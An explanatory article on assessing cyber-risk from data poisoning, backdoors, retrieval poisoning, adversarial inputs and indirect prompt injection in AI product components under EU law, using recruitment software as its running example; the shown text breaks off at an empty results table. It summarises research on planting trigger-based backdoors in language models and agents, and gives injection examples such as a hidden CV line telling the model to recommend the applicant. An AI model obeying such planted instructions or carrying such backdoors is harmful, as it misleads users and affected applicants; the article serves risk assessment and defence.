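# Assessing the cyber-risk of data poisoning and adversarial attacks on AI components in products

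## What is an AI product component, and what can go wrong with it?

Data poisoning and adversarial attacks are ways to deliberately make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In an adversarial attack, also called evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and gives it an input designed to cause an error. Both are now product security concerns because manufacturers build trained models into goods ranging from cars to office software. Two European Union (EU) laws are relevant to these attacks. The AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems in certain sensitive uses, and the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market.

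An AI component is the part of a product that learns from data or runs a trained model, together with the data, weights and interfaces it depends on. It is rarely the whole product. A recruitment program, for example, has login pages and a database like other office software, as well as a model that scores applicants.

Suppose an employer uses such a program and receives four hundred applications for one job. The software scores each application against the job description and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can overrule the list but is unlikely to read all the applications. In *Employment*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, the European Commission classes a tool like this as high-risk because recruiters rely mainly on the scores and rankings, which could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. The strict requirements for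 such systems apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

The employer in this example runs the software on its own servers, so the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software supplied commercially in the EU. The Act covers a cloud service only when the manufacturer is responsible for the service's software and the product could not perform one of its functions without the service.

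### The parts, and where an attacker could touch them

The component begins as a large language model, a program that processes and produces text. A supplier has trained it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits the data. Everything the model has learned is stored in these weights, which nobody sets by hand. The manufacturer of the recruitment software buys this pre-trained model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Here, that dataset is several years of old applications, each with a recruiter's decision.

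At the employer's end, another piece of code loads the weights and runs the model on each new application. *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on AI cybersecurity that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, calls this code the inference component. Before the model scores an application, the software looks up the job description, the employer's hiring criteria and a list of recognised diplomas. The application is the input, and the output is a score, a place in the ranking and a line or two of justification.

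| Part | Who holds it | How an attacker could touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier | Publish or alter web pages that the supplier will collect |
| Pre-trained model | The supplier, then the manufacturer | Alter or replace the model before it reaches the manufacturer |
| Fine-tuning data | The manufacturer | Slip false applications or changed decisions into the records |
| Weights | The manufacturer, then every employer with a copy | Break into storage and change the numbers, or steal them |
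| Code that runs the model | The manufacturer, then every employer with a copy | Exploit a bug, or tamper with an outside software library |
| Documents the model looks up | The employer | Edit a document, or hide instructions in one |
| Input | The applicant | Word or format an application so that the model errs |
| Output | The employer | Intercept or change scores, or study many of them to infer what the model learned from |

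How far the damage spreads differs from row to row. Editing one employer's hiring criteria affects that employer's vacancies, while tampering with the pre-trained model affects every employer that buys the software, and perhaps other products built on the same model. The manufacturer also has the least control over the pre-trained model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, note that organisations become more exposed as they rely more on pre-trained models. The input has a different weakness, which is that the product must accept documents from strangers to work.

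### Four kinds of attack

Security specialists describe what an attacker can damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs have access to information. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised people can use a system when they want to. For the recruitment software, these mean that applicants' CVs should stay private, the ranking should reflect the applications, and the list should be there when the recruiter needs it.

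*Data poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, if someone adds fake applications from one college's graduates to the manufacturer's records, all marked as rejected, the trained model scores that college's graduates too low. Retrieval poisoning corrupts documents that the model looks up while running. CEN-CENELEC counts this as data poisoning too, but the repair is different. The employer can restore a document in minutes, whereas the effect of bad training data stays in the model's weights.

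*Model poisoning* changes the model directly. For example, a dishonest engineer at the supplier might alter the weights so that any application containing a certain odd phrase goes to the top of the list. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through poisoned data.

An *adversarial attack* comes later, when the model is in use. For example, an applicant rewords a CV, without adding any qualifications, until the model gives it a high score. If the model is a language model, the applicant can also use a cruder method, indirect prompt injection, by hiding a line in the CV that instructs the model to recommend them.

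A *confidentiality attack* extracts information from an AI component. An outsider who sends the software many test applications and compares the scores may work out whether a particular person's old application was in the fine-tuning data.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires the security measures for a high-risk system to address all four where appropriate, along with "model flaws". CEN-CENELEC defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation. Such a flaw exists even without an attack, but an attacker can exploit it.

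The kinds of attack do not map one-to-one to the security properties. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under both integrity and availability, since one attacker may want the model to give a single wrong answer and another may want to make it useless to everyone. They also describe energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a service using only the queries an attacker sends to it.

### Correct code, wrong answer

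An ordinary software flaw, such as a missing password check on one page, is in the code, where someone can find and correct it. A poisoned model can rank applications wrongly in the way an attacker chose even though the training code works as intended and the code that runs the model has no bug, because the attacker's data shaped the model's weights. A reviewer cannot read those weights the way one reads code. To repair the model, the manufacturer may have to find the bad data and train again, or buy a different model. Adversarial attacks raise a similar difficulty, because a model may be right on nearly every genuine application and still fail on one built to defeat it.

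It is also harder to be certain that a defence works. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No equivalent proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so developers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

A real incident can involve both sorts of weakness. The EU's legislators noted that attackers may target training data and models, and may also exploit the ordinary computer systems underneath (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*). An outsider who wants to change the weights on the employer's server has to break into the server first. In another form of conventional hacking, which CEN-CENELEC describes, the model file carries malicious code that runs when the software loads it.

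A model can also be wrong without an attacker. If past recruiters favoured men, a model fine-tuned on their decisions may favour men too. For a woman who gets no interview, the result is the same as if someone had poisoned the data. But the manufacturer has to look for skew in genuine records rather than for an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

### Who would attack, and how much it would matter

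A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues define the attacker's goals in terms of the properties already described: breaking availability, violating integrity or compromising privacy (their word for confidentiality). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and uses the same interfaces as ordinary users. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

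Their scheme covers the attacker's access in the most detail. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model, the source code, or the inputs during use. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues also ask whether a poisoner controls the labels, meaning the right answers attached to the training examples. In the recruitment records, the labels are the recruiters' decisions. Poisoning is harder for someone who can submit applications but cannot change the decisions than for someone who can change both.

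Applied to the recruitment software, the scheme separates very different people. A job applicant wants a better place on one list, knows almost nothing about the model and can change one document. The applicant never sees the score and learns only weeks later whether an interview follows. An engineer at the supplier may know the whole design and be able to change the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and testers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system withstands the worst case. But secrecy gives little protection to a product on general sale, because somebody could buy a licence, install a copy and query it continuously, and would then know much more than any single applicant.

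A threat model describes what could happen, while risk also covers how likely it is and how bad it would be. The Cyber Resilience Act defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, expressed as a combination of the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood of the incident. European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's more general definition, the probability of harm combined with its severity. Neither definition gives a formula. An assessor may use figures or grades such as "low" and "high", but either way has to compare unlike risks. For example, applicants who doctor their CVs are probably common but each distort only one list, while a backdoor in the supplier's model is probably rare but could distort thousands of lists before anyone noticed. Defences lower these risks without removing them, and the risk that remains is called the residual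 risk.

The two definitions overlap less than they seem to. If an attacker makes the software mark down qualified women, the servers keep running and the employer still fills its vacancies, so the employer may see little that it would call loss or disruption. The harm falls on applicants, who are not the manufacturer's customers and may never learn of it.

### The people responsible, and the people affected

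In EU law, the company that makes the recruitment software and sells it under its own name is a *manufacturer* under the Cyber Resilience Act and a *provider* under the AI Act. The employer that uses the software is a *deployer*. The supplier of the pre-trained model may be a manufacturer too, since components sold separately count as products. The software company is still responsible when it buys in the model, because a manufacturer must exercise due diligence over third-party components.

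Applicants hold none of these roles, but they have rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Article 21*, a page by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), sets out the Charter's ban on discrimination on any ground, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. The Charter also protects privacy and personal data, and gives people whose rights have been violated a right to an effective remedy. Software that ranks job applications can affect all of these rights.

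The last sentence of the European Commission's *Recital 77*, in the preamble to the AI Act, concerns products that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and are also high-risk AI systems. The cybersecurity risk assessment of such a product should consider attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how the AI system is used, behaves or performs. It should also cover weaknesses specific to AI, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act contains almost the same wording.

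A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by itself. A manufacturer that wants to follow this one would need to find out how someone could corrupt or mislead the model, how likely that is, how much the available defences would help, and whose rights would suffer if they failed. The recital gives no method for weighing an applicant's right to equal treatment against the likelihood and cost of a security incident.

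## How does poisoned data change a component?

Training searches for the weights that fit the data best, so an attacker who controls part of the data can steer the search. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

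The right-hand part is ordinary training. D is the clean data, D_p is the poison, and θ is the model's weights. The training code finds θ*, the weights with the smallest error on D and D_p combined. The left-hand part describes the attack. δ is the set of changes the attacker makes to the poison records, and Δ is the range of changes open to the attacker, such as those too small for a human checker to notice. The attacker picks the δ from Δ that makes the trained model's error on V, a set of clean examples, as large as possible.

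### A threshold that moves

Suppose a simple component sorts job applicants by a single test score between 0 and 100. It learns from the records of past applicants, whom recruiters either rejected (class A) or interviewed (class B). Class A has 1,000 records with an average score of 40, and class B has an average of 60. Training calculates the two averages and sets a threshold halfway between them, at 50. An applicant who scores 51 gets an interview.

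Now an attacker adds 50 records with the value 100, all labelled A. The average of class A becomes (1,000 × 40 + 50 × 100) / 1,050, or about 42.9, and the threshold moves to about 51.4. The applicant with the value 51 falls into class A and gets no interview.

The attacker chose 100 because higher false values move the threshold further and 100 is the top of the scale. A tighter limit would make the attack harder. If the manufacturer discarded every rejected record above 70, and no honest record was that high, 50 false records could move the threshold only to about 50.7, and the attacker would need 72 of them to catch the applicant with 51. More honest data would also help. With 10,000 honest records in class A, 50 false ones at 100 would move the threshold only to about 50.15. The effect on this component depends on the poison's share of the data, but large language models behave differently.

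Attackers can seldom solve the formula exactly for a large model, since they must retrain the model to see the effect of each change to the poison. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists the need for repeated training as an open problem, along with two others. The methods of the time assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set, and many worked less well when the victim used a different model design or different training settings. In the language-model experiments described here, researchers mostly skip the calculation and instead write documents containing what they want the model to learn, then mix them into the training data.

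### Poison that an accuracy test misses

The attacker in the formula above wants the model to be wrong as often as possible. The simplest method is label flipping, or attaching wrong answers to training examples. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), label flipping lowers a model's overall performance, while backdoors leave its accuracy on clean inputs intact. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of poisoning and illustrate them with a program that reads street signs.

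| Kind of poisoning | Effect on the sign reader | Result of an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers overall accuracy | Misreads stop signs in general as speed limits | A lower score |
| Aims at chosen cases | Misreads one particular stop sign | Almost the same score, even if that sign is in the test |
| Plants a backdoor | Misreads any stop sign that carries the trigger | The same score, unless the test includes the trigger |

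The last two get past the test because the attacker plans for it. For both, Cinà and colleagues replace the attacker's half of the formula with a sum to be made as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{\star}) + L(V_t, \theta^{\star})$$

V_t contains the cases the attacker is targeting, each paired with the answer the attacker wants. For a backdoor, these cases contain the trigger. The first term is the model's error on ordinary clean cases, which is roughly what an accuracy test measures, and the attacker now wants it low. A manufacturer who tests the recruitment software on 2,000 genuine applications would learn almost nothing about a backdoor triggered by one odd phrase, because none of the applications is likely to contain that phrase.

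Checking the labels does not rule out poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and slightly alters the examples. Someone who can submit job applications but has no say over recruiters' decisions might still influence what a hiring model learns.

### Getting poison into web data

Until 2023, it was unclear whether an outsider could reliably poison the web data that suppliers collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular image datasets, which are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and put up different images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. To test whether such small amounts matter, the team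 trained a model on one of these datasets after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts, the model put the targeted image in the category the team had chosen.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in the snapshots that developers use for training, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They found no sign that anyone had used the lapsed addresses for poisoning. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets added digital fingerprints that let a user detect a changed image. The prices and the gaps are therefore out of date, although three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints.

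Wikipedia is a small part of today's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They split a comment's path into the training data into three steps and estimated the probability of each. About 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl had a comment section. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training data.

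These odds are low for a single comment, but programs can post comments in bulk. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to target about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out online advertisements, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers collect. The researchers posted nothing on live sites and tested one openly published set of filters, so the odds could be quite different for a commercial developer's data. Spam protection on real sites would also lower the odds.

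### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models look safer, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are safer by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

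The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. Souly and colleagues measured how much more unpredictable the output became after the trigger and found rises of more than 200, on a scale where a rise of 50 means visible damage. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the dilution.

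Gibberish suits this kind of experiment because researchers can observe it in a raw model, before any further training. It is also one of the simplest things a model could learn, and it is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler or more harmful behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor lasts through post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

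In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with false medical articles significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's leader works. Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The attack needed no trigger because the poison made the model less reliable on certain topics. The result is a percentage of one dataset, so it does not show whether the same number of articles would be enough in a larger one.

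### What survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions left open by the gibberish experiments. They trained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three rounds to make it an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to plant a harmful behaviour, in which the agent would download a program from the attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared.

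The team tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request. The table shows the share of test requests on which the agent, after all the clean training, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

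| Weights in the model | Ordinary file path | Unusual string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack is less likely to succeed on any single attempt, but an attacker who waits for many users to encounter the trigger needs only one success. Tests without the trigger did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never issued the harmful command.

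This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can outlast clean training, but not that 250 documents could plant one. The experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run with the unusual string. They did not try smaller amounts with the file path, so the minimum number of documents needed for the more dangerous trigger is unknown. An assessor should treat 250 as a finding about one simple behaviour, not as a general threshold.

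In an experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training, whereas in the work of Hu and colleagues they kept more. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, and checked which company the models preferred. With 0.1% poisoned data, their largest model, of 1.3 billion weights, leaned 19 percentage points further towards the favoured company than a clean model did. Post-training on clean conversations reduced this to 2.6 points, while the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

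The most likely reason is that the two teams planted different kinds of behavior. A general preference between two companies affects ordinary conversation, so training on ordinary conversation may weaken or remove it. Clean training has little chance to correct a rule tied to a trigger, because the rule rarely activates during that training. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is right, post-training would offer some protection against poison that biases a model's general opinions, but much less against backdoors.

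### Fine-tuning records and user feedback

The recruitment software's fine-tuning data is far smaller than the supplier's dataset, but adding genuine records may still do little to counter a few hundred false ones. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning. They trained a model of 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, so the hidden behaviour was harmful, unlike the gibberish in their other test. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They found the same when they fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models through the company's public service.

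*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the rule has limits. In its experiments, the poisoned examples were meant to teach models to answer in German when the user was called Michael. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example, on average, in each batch (the group of examples a model processes at one time). With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. The threshold for learning the behaviour could be sharp. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned it from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

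A backdoor can also fail to form when too much of the data is poisoned. As the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset grew, the rate of German answers rose and then fell. One model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples never showed the behaviour, however long it was trained. If a manufacturer suspects a batch of records and trains a trial model on that batch alone, the model could therefore show no backdoor even though the same records would plant one when mixed with good data.

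Attackers can also poison a product through the user feedback it learns from. Many developers collect votes on a model's answers and train the model to give more answers like the ones people approve of. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and the ordinary upvote and downvote buttons. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the attacker can reward those that lean the way they want. The team used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news and to make the model write less secure code. If the recruitment software learned from recruiters' corrections across all its customers, one dishonest recruiter could in principle affect other employers' rankings. The size of the effect would depend on how much weight the manufacturer gave to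 each account.

### A poisoned model from a supplier

Cinà and colleagues describe an extreme form of reliance on a supplier, in which a company outsources all of a model's training. The company can measure the returned model's accuracy on its own records but never sees the data the firm actually used. A dishonest firm knows about that check and makes sure the model passes it.

An experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning a purchased model on trusted data only partly removes a backdoor. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. Afterwards the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so a buyer comparing the two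 scores would have had no reason for suspicion.

An attacker can also prepare for the buyer's training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to rework a backdoored model before its release so that the backdoor better withstands fine-tuning and later training by trial and reward. They studied agents that write software. The 40% in the earlier experiment is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined supplier could achieve.

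Model poisoning can do similar damage without poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. As with a backdoor, the altered model looks normal to a buyer who runs only general tests.

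*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, explains that safer file formats can stop a model file from running hidden code when software loads it, but do not affect what the model has learned. A digital signature shows who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it does not protect against a supplier who poisoned the model or unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

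### Documents the model looks up

Retrieval poisoning needs no training run, so two conditions replace the inner half of the formula. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), the software's search step has to pick the attacker's document from the store, and the model then has to accept the document's claims. The attack fails if the search ranks the document too low or the model relies on another source instead.

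Both conditions are often easy to meet. *TRIS* (2026) cites an earlier attack in which five false documents per question were enough to change the answer more than 90% of the time, and *ToxicRAG* limits the attacker to one document per question. These numbers are small, but an attacker who wants to distort many different answers still has to plant many documents, whereas one backdoor can activate wherever its trigger appears. However, a planted document can affect many queries and sessions, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). In the recruitment software, one altered entry in the list of recognised diplomas could affect every applicant who holds that diploma until somebody corrected it.

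Incorrect data can mislead even a capable model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5, which answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without any documents, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave it outdated medical documents, these overrode the correct answer in 74 of 83 cases. The rate was lower for law, at 12 of 46, and lower still for computer code and public policy, though with fewer than 20 questions each. The documents were out of date, not forged, so an employer who forgets to update its hiring criteria could cause the same kind of error as someone who tampers with them.

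## How do adversarial inputs mislead a finished component?

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to choose what the finished model receives. The weights are now fixed, so the attacker no longer has to predict how training will respond. Take an ordinary input x whose correct answer is y. An adversarial example x* is the altered version of x that raises the model's error the most without going beyond a set limit:

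$$x^{\star} \in \arg\max_{x' :\; D(x,\,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),\, y)$$

Here f is the trained model, L is its error, D measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance. For images, this often means that no pixel may change by more than ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) measure a model's robustness by averaging this worst error over many ordinary inputs. They warn that testers usually cannot calculate the exact maximum for a real model. Testers instead run the best attacks they have and report the worst error they find, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

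Some attackers need the component to make a specific mistake. For example, a malware writer wants a scanner to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program as malicious.

### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to show how tiny changes can alter an answer. The attacker raises every feature with a positive weight by ε and lowers every feature with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score the same way. Suppose there are n = 1,000 features, the average absolute weight is m = 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The score then moves by

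$$\epsilon \times m \times n = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 1.0$$

If the features run from 0 to 1 and the model accepts any input that scores above zero, an input that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and is accepted, though no feature moved by more than a tenth of its range. With only ten features, the same attack would move the score by 0.01, so an attacker can move the score much further on inputs with many features, such as images.

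Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have the same absolute value and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by only about 0.03. A manufacturer who tests a component by adding random noise would see almost no sign of this weakness.

A similar attack works on neural networks, even though they are not linear. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each feature rose slightly, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read the altered digits, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

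Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. The networks in that study behaved less linearly between an ordinary image and its adversarial version than they did in a random direction. The sum above, which is exact for a linear model, is therefore at best part of the explanation for a deep network.

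### What the attacker knows

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights. Google had published the weights of a small model that Gmail used to identify the type of an attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied this model in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

One test used 1,130 files of 113 types. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing five of them made it misidentify 90% of the files. Some of those changes would have broken the file, so a second test, on seven common formats, allowed only changes that kept the file working. In that test, 13 bytes had to be changed for the model to misidentify 90% of the files.

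A misidentified file goes to a scanner built for another file type, which may miss the malware. With Gmail's permission, the team sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. To do this, they had to evade Gmail's other file-type checks as well as fool the model. Google has since changed the model, and these attacks no longer work on Gmail.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can send it queries and learn from the answers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest in which entrants tried to get phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) past a detector they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no mathematical optimisation.

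Some products are hard to query. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose outer layers are meant to block large-scale attacks such as mass querying. Its verdict also does not appear immediately. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in an organisation's traffic, are not built for outsiders to query. The recruitment software has no such protection against someone who buys a licence.

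The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, build adversarial examples that fool it, and use them on the real product. This can work because different models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues measured how well keeping the model secret protects against this attack. With ten bytes changed, examples built on one substitute fooled a separately trained copy of the file-type model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the weights. But when the team trained more substitutes and built examples that fooled all of them, the rate rose towards that of a direct attack. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also helped, until the team trained enough substitutes to push the rate above 90% again.

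Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder, which may be enough to deter an attacker with little to gain, but it is a poor basis for calling a product secure. Carlini and colleagues argue that a good secret is one that the defender can easily replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. The weights of the recruitment model meet neither very well, because replacing them means training the model again and every employer with a copy can query it without limit. If the manufacturer started from a pre-trained model that anyone can download, an attacker could probably use that model as a good starting point for a substitute.

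### Stickers, cameras and cars

An attacker who alters an image file can set every pixel exactly, but one who alters a real object, such as a road sign, controls only its surface. The camera records that surface in changing light and from changing distances and angles, and adds blur and colour errors. A distant sign may fill only a few dozen pixels, too few to show the fine detail of a pattern. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that a printer can reproduce and that still misleads the component under these conditions.

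Since 2017, researchers have misled sign-recognition models by using stickers or printed posters on stop signs, but they tested nearly all of these attacks on academic models, not on cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three of the attacks on four car models sold in the United States, each time trying to make the car miss a sign. The team did not have the cars' software, so it built the patterns using two substitute recognition models.

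One of the cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. These five recognition functions, three attacks and two substitutes made 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried from one model to another.

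Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the gap. Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it would hide the sign only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An attack that makes the car detect a false sign benefits from the same memory, because it has to work only once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed 65% of the time.

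Memory cannot fully explain the results, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car fooled by two attacks had it. The cars' models may also have been too different from the substitutes for the attacks to work. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons and tested no false signs on the cars, so the 6.67% is not a general rate for attacks on road-sign recognition. The results do show that a success rate measured on a model alone can be badly wrong for the product that contains it, and that one product can fail every time even when the average is low.

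### Instructions hidden in content

Indirect prompt injection resembles an adversarial attack in that the attacker changes only what the model reads, not its weights. However, according to the OECD's summary of the NIST classification, adversarial attacks of this kind, called evasion, come under predictive AI, which covers tasks like sorting images, while indirect prompt injection comes under generative AI.

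A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has looked up as one sequence of text. This text does not separate commands from data as an ordinary program does, and the model is trained to follow written instructions, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if the user had written it. Many products also give the model tools, which are functions it can call to send an email, edit a file or run a command. A model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps is called an agent, and a successful injection of instructions can make it act for the attacker.

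*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message is a marketing email written by an attacker. Instructions inside it lead the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

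The formula at the start of this section does not fit this attack well, because ε has no obvious counterpart. The attacker can write anything at any length in the marketing email, rather than slightly altering an honest one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes prompt injection harder to study than the older problem. With images, a computer can follow the gradient to a strong attack. Text comes in separate words, so gradients help much less. People still find the strongest attacks by hand, so a tester who finds no successful injection may have missed one that works.

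### Success rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, covering 40 tasks and a mix of older and newer models. The news site VentureBeat reported the results the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for the later Claude Opus 5, some of which come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition.

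| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
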